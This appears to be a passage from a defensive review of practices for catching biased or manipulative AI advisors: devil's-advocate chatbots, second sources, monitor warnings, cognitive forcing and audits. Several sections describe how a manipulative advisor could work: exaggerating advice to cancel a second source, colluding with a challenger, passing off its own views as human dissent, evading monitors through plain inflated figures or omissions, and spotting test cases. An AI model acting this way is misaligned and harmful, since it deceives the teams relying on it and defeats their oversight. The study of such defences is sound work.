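The AI in this experiment also had a hidden flaw, because the researchers had trained it on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences. It was right about only 37.5 percent of such defendants in the experiment, compared with 62.5 percent of the others. The AI thus resembled an advisor with a bias on certain questions, although it had no hidden aim. The devil's advocate did not reliably help groups reject the AI's wrong predictions about these defendants. In one group, it asked whether the AI was biased against Black defendants. But it objected to every prediction and had no information about the AI's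 training, so members had little reason to take that objection more seriously than the rest.

The groups that argued with the devil's advocate chatbot about the AI's predictions were the most accurate, but they rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information less useful, at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. A team that judged the chatbot by how the discussion felt might stop using it even if it helped.

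### A chatbot that speaks for the minority

A team member who notices that an AI's advice is biased may not dare to object if senior colleagues accept it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could help. At the South Korean university UNIST, the researchers put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a safe option and the junior's favoured a bold one. The seniors also believed they would decide whether the junior earned a bonus.

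Each group made one decision without AI and one with a chatbot running GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also send the chatbot private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this.

Juniors were more satisfied with the decision when the chatbot only made its own counterarguments. When it also passed on the juniors' views, they felt less safe speaking up than they did without AI (3.2 versus 4.3 out of 7). Some seniors dismissed the chatbot's messages ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said), and juniors whose views it had posted felt ignored. Across the experiment, about 80 percent of decisions followed the seniors' preference.

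This experiment had no AI advisor and no correct answers, so it can't show whether the chatbot would help a group reject wrong advice. It does suggest that giving a dissenter another way to voice disagreement achieves little if the majority doesn't have to respond. Lee and colleagues propose requiring a short reply from each member before the group finalizes its decision.

Letting an AI pass on views in secret also gives it a way to manipulate the team. If nobody can tell a colleague's objection from one the AI has invented, an AI with a hidden aim can present its own case as possible human dissent. Some participants wondered whether the chatbot was introducing an outside agenda.

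### When the challenger is a copy or a manipulator

Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so a challenger that runs on the same model as the advisor may argue fluently against a recommendation without questioning the false assumption behind it. If someone has given both the same hidden aim, such as favouring one contractor, the challenger can raise weak objections to that contractor and strong ones to its rivals.

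A fake challenge can be worse than no challenge. Suppose a committee believes that 5 percent of its AI's recommendations are manipulated, and that a challenger will expose 60 percent of those while wrongly discrediting 10 percent of the honest ones. When a recommendation survives the challenge, the committee should lower its estimate of the chance of manipulation from 5 to 2.3 percent. But if the challenger is secretly working with the advisor, surviving the challenge is no evidence that the recommendation is honest, and the committee will trust it more anyway.

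A manipulative challenger can undermine even an honest advisor by attacking only the good advice that stands in its way. A different company's model is a safer choice as the challenger. The committee should also record the objections so that it can later check whether the challenger went easier on one contractor.

### A second source of advice

*Does More Advice Help?*, a 2024 paper by Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin, reports three experiments on second opinions. Individuals who always saw a second opinion beside an AI's advice accepted less of the AI's wrong advice but also less of its right advice, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask for another person's opinion, asking sometimes led them to accept less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

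A team that asks only when in doubt may miss altered answers, because a manipulative advisor can try to avoid raising doubts about them.

A second source of advice can also reduce the influence of the first. In the city manager experiment from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the city's AI had a weight of 0.65 when it was the only source and 0.37 when a personal AI also gave a forecast. At those weights, a 10-point bias in the city's AI would cause a shift of 6.5 points in the first case and 3.7 in the second. The forecasting tasks differed between these rounds, so the second source may not explain the whole drop.

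In ten other rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's forecast. They succeeded in 51 percent of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25 percent when it had ten. Of the 69 participants, 20 never saw the forecast. If people saw that forecast only a quarter of the time, a 10-point bias would shift their answers by 5.8 points on average, so most of the protection would be lost.

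An advisor can also adapt to a second source. In the paper's mathematical model, the advisor tries to steer the final decision to a particular target. If it can predict the second source's answer and knows that people will see that answer, it can exaggerate its own advice enough to cancel the source's influence completely. With the weights above, the city's AI would have to add 17.6 points instead of 10 to move the forecast by 6.5.

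If the advisor can't predict whether people will consult the second source, no single exaggeration will hit its target in both cases. Adding 17.6 points would move the forecast by 11.4 points if nobody consulted the second source, well past the target. This uncertainty is less of a deterrent to an advisor whose goal is to get as much money as possible for its contractor. The advisor also has to predict the second source's answer to cancel its effect, so a person, or a model the advisor can't access, makes a better second source than a popular chatbot.

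The researchers tested this kind of adjustment for a harmless purpose. In some rounds, the city's AI gave a forecast that was wrong by the same amount as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction. Participants didn't know this. Their final forecasts were off by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the city's AI gave its ordinary advice, though the difference could be chance. Averaging the two AIs' forecasts would have given the exact answer, but participants also gave weight to their own first forecasts and did not weight the two AIs equally.

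A team can also investigate when two sources differ widely. Suppose two AIs are each typically off by 5 points, with independent errors, and one of them adds 15 points on five questions in every hundred. If the team investigates whenever they differ by more than 14 points, it will check about seven questions in a hundred, including nearly three of the altered ones, and leave most of the honest advice alone. But if the manipulative AI adds only 8 points, the team will catch just one altered answer in five, and if both AIs share the bias, the gap won't reveal it.

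### Labels and warnings

A label can show people that an advisor has an interest in their choice, but the "sponsored" labels described earlier did not significantly reduce how often people chose sponsored books. A warning can instead flag a particular message as someone reads it.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 150 individuals, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot running GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattering the user or describing one hotel more warmly than another, in ten of its 28 messages. A separate AI model monitored the conversation, and when it detected a tactic, some participants saw an animated dog bark and display a warning.

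| Help that participants received | How often they followed the manipulative messages |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| The briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

With 30 people in each condition, only the warnings that people could dismiss made a significant difference compared with no help. Their benefit was clearest when participants chose between two hotels and the chatbot favoured the lower-rated, more expensive one. Half of the participants without help chose that hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who could dismiss the warnings.

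Most of the other decisions had no option that was clearly worse. For example, participants accepted or declined a suggestion that came with a compliment, and the suggestion may have been good. The published results therefore don't show how much good advice the warnings led people to reject.

The warnings seem to have changed people's choices without making them better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag messages they found manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged any of the ten scripted messages.

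The monitor also made mistakes. For participants who could dismiss the warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted tactics and raised an average of 4.1 false alarms on the other 18 messages. If only five messages in a hundred were manipulative, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 26 warnings, and only about four would be right. People might soon start to ignore the warnings. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decision-making, mentions such "alert fatigue" among doctors.

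This monitor looked for recognisable tactics, such as flattery and lopsided descriptions. It would probably miss an inflated cost estimate stated plainly, or a fact the advisor left out. A monitor can also steer people itself, so Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend an independent audit of it too.

### Steps that make people think first

Cognitive forcing uses interface steps that require people to reason before they can accept advice. The written reply in the warning experiment was one such step. It did no better than a warning people could dismiss, though the difference could be chance.

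Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested two other interventions in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), with 214 individuals who used an AI for writing tasks. The AI showed them its plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan. Others had to consider how the result would change if the AI altered a step in the plan. A third group did both, and the rest did neither.

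Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental effort. Participants thought the question about altering a step was more helpful, so asking users which they prefer is a poor way to choose between them. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining the two may be ineffective or even harmful.

Cognitive forcing has not worked in other tests. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of a biased AI, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* also cites work in which forcing worsened automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence.

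The effort required to reject advice also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. If a committee can accept an AI's advice with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, that process encourages deference.

Experts doing their own work may need these steps less than the participants in many experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four studies without it, the participants were experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Five of the other nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or special knowledge of it.

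A prompt to look for assumptions could help the road committee notice that the AI's recommendation depends on an inflated repair cost, if a member knows what repairs cost. It is less likely to reveal a fact the AI left out. If the AI is honest 95 times out of 100, members may also start filling in the form without thinking long before they reach a dishonest answer.

### Explanations

An explanation can help people judge advice, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. Fluent reasons can make an AI seem competent even if nobody checks them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. *Who Does What?* cites a finding that explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

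Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less work than solving the problem. Team members can quickly check the sum of a list of costs, for example, but not a forecast of how well a contractor will perform. In another study they cite, people were better at judging arguments when the AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation.

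A manipulative advisor writes its own explanations, so a committee should ask for facts it can check elsewhere. If the AI supports its choice of contractor with five factual claims, one of them false, a committee that checks two at random has a 40 percent chance of finding the false one. If all five are true but the AI has left out the contractor's late deliveries, checking the claims will not reveal the omission.

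The committee could look for what is missing by asking a different source to make the strongest case for the rival contractor. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists arguments for alternatives as one proposed way to stop people from looking only for evidence that supports their view.

### Auditing the advisor's record

An audit examines many recommendations together, so it can reveal a pattern that no single recommendation would. A team can compare the AI's answers with the correct answers, once those are known, or with estimates that members wrote down before they saw the advice. The team should check how large the differences are and whether they favour someone in particular.

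A rare bias takes many cases to detect, partly because a small sample may not contain any altered answers. If an AI alters a share q of its answers, the chance that a random sample of n answers contains at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the AI alters 5 percent of its answers, an auditor needs a sample of 59 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered answer. If it alters 1 percent, the auditor needs 299.

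The auditor must also tell altered answers from honest mistakes. In the earlier example, the AI is typically off by 5 points and adds 15 points to five answers in every hundred. On average, this raises its answers by only 0.75 points, while its individual errors vary by about 6. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the bias with the usual 5 percent significance test, an auditor needs roughly

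number of cases = 7.85 × (variation in errors / average bias)²

which is about 500.

An auditor who suspects a particular contractor needs far fewer cases. Suppose this contractor stands to gain on ten questions in every hundred, and the AI raises its answer on half of those. The average bias across all ten is then 7.5 points. The table shows how many cases an auditor would need, with a slight correction for small samples. In the last column, the auditor doesn't know the correct answers and instead uses the average of three members' independent estimates, each typically off by 10 points.

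| Questions in the audit | Cases needed with correct answers | Cases needed with members' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | about 500 | about 960 |
| Only those where the contractor stands to gain | about 14 | about 18 |

The committee would still have to make about 140 decisions to collect 14 relevant cases, or 180 to collect 18. But members' estimates are available immediately, while the correct answers may take years to emerge. The estimates are useful only if the members don't favour or oppose the contractor themselves, and if the AI's earlier advice hasn't influenced them.

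If the auditor doesn't know whom to suspect and tests 20 contractors, about one honest contractor will look suspicious by chance. A stricter test avoids this but roughly doubles the number of cases needed per contractor.

An audit can also miss a bias if it samples the wrong cases. Before the group task in the devil's advocate experiment, participants saw the AI's results on eight practice cases, and it was right on six of them. None of the eight involved Black defendants with few earlier offences, the group the AI was usually wrong about. More cases of the same kind would have given participants more confidence in the AI without revealing the bias.

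The committee can check for favouritism without waiting for outcomes by giving the AI the same two bids twice, swapping the contractors' names the second time. An honest AI should recommend the same bid both times, apart from random variation. The test can miss favouritism if the AI recognises the contractor from other details or realises that it is being tested, so the committee should make test cases look like real ones.

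An audit can't undo the decisions that a manipulative advisor influenced before anyone noticed, but it can limit how long the manipulation continues.

### Comparing the practices

None of these experiments tested a practice on groups whose AI was usually honest but occasionally manipulative, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on how each practice works.

| Practice | Evidence | Cost | Likely effect on a manipulative advisor |
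|---|---|---|---|
| AI devil's advocate | 120 groups with AI advice: small gain in accuracy, no significant drop in acceptance of wrong advice | Longer discussions, lower ratings of teammates' contributions | Small, and harmful if the same party controls the advisor and the challenger |
| Chatbot that passes on a junior's views | 24 groups, without AI advice or correct answers | Juniors felt less safe speaking up | Unknown, and it gives an AI a way to disguise its own views |
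| Second source | Individuals: less influence for each source, but people often skip a source that takes effort to consult | People reject some right advice | Moderate if the source is independent and hard to predict |
| Labels that disclose an interest | Individuals: no significant effect on choices | Low | Small |
| Warnings from a monitor | 150 individuals: followed manipulative messages 54% of the time, compared with 72% without help | False alarms, effect on right advice unknown | Moderate against obvious tactics, small against altered figures and omissions |
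| Steps that make people think first | Individuals: mixed results | Time and fatigue | Can expose a false assumption, but less likely to expose an omission |
| Explanations | Individuals: mixed results | Can make wrong advice more convincing | Helpful only if the team can check the claims, otherwise may increase the advisor's influence |
| Audit of the record | Calculations only | From about 14 relevant cases to several hundred | Potentially large, but only after many decisions and if the auditor looks at the right cases |
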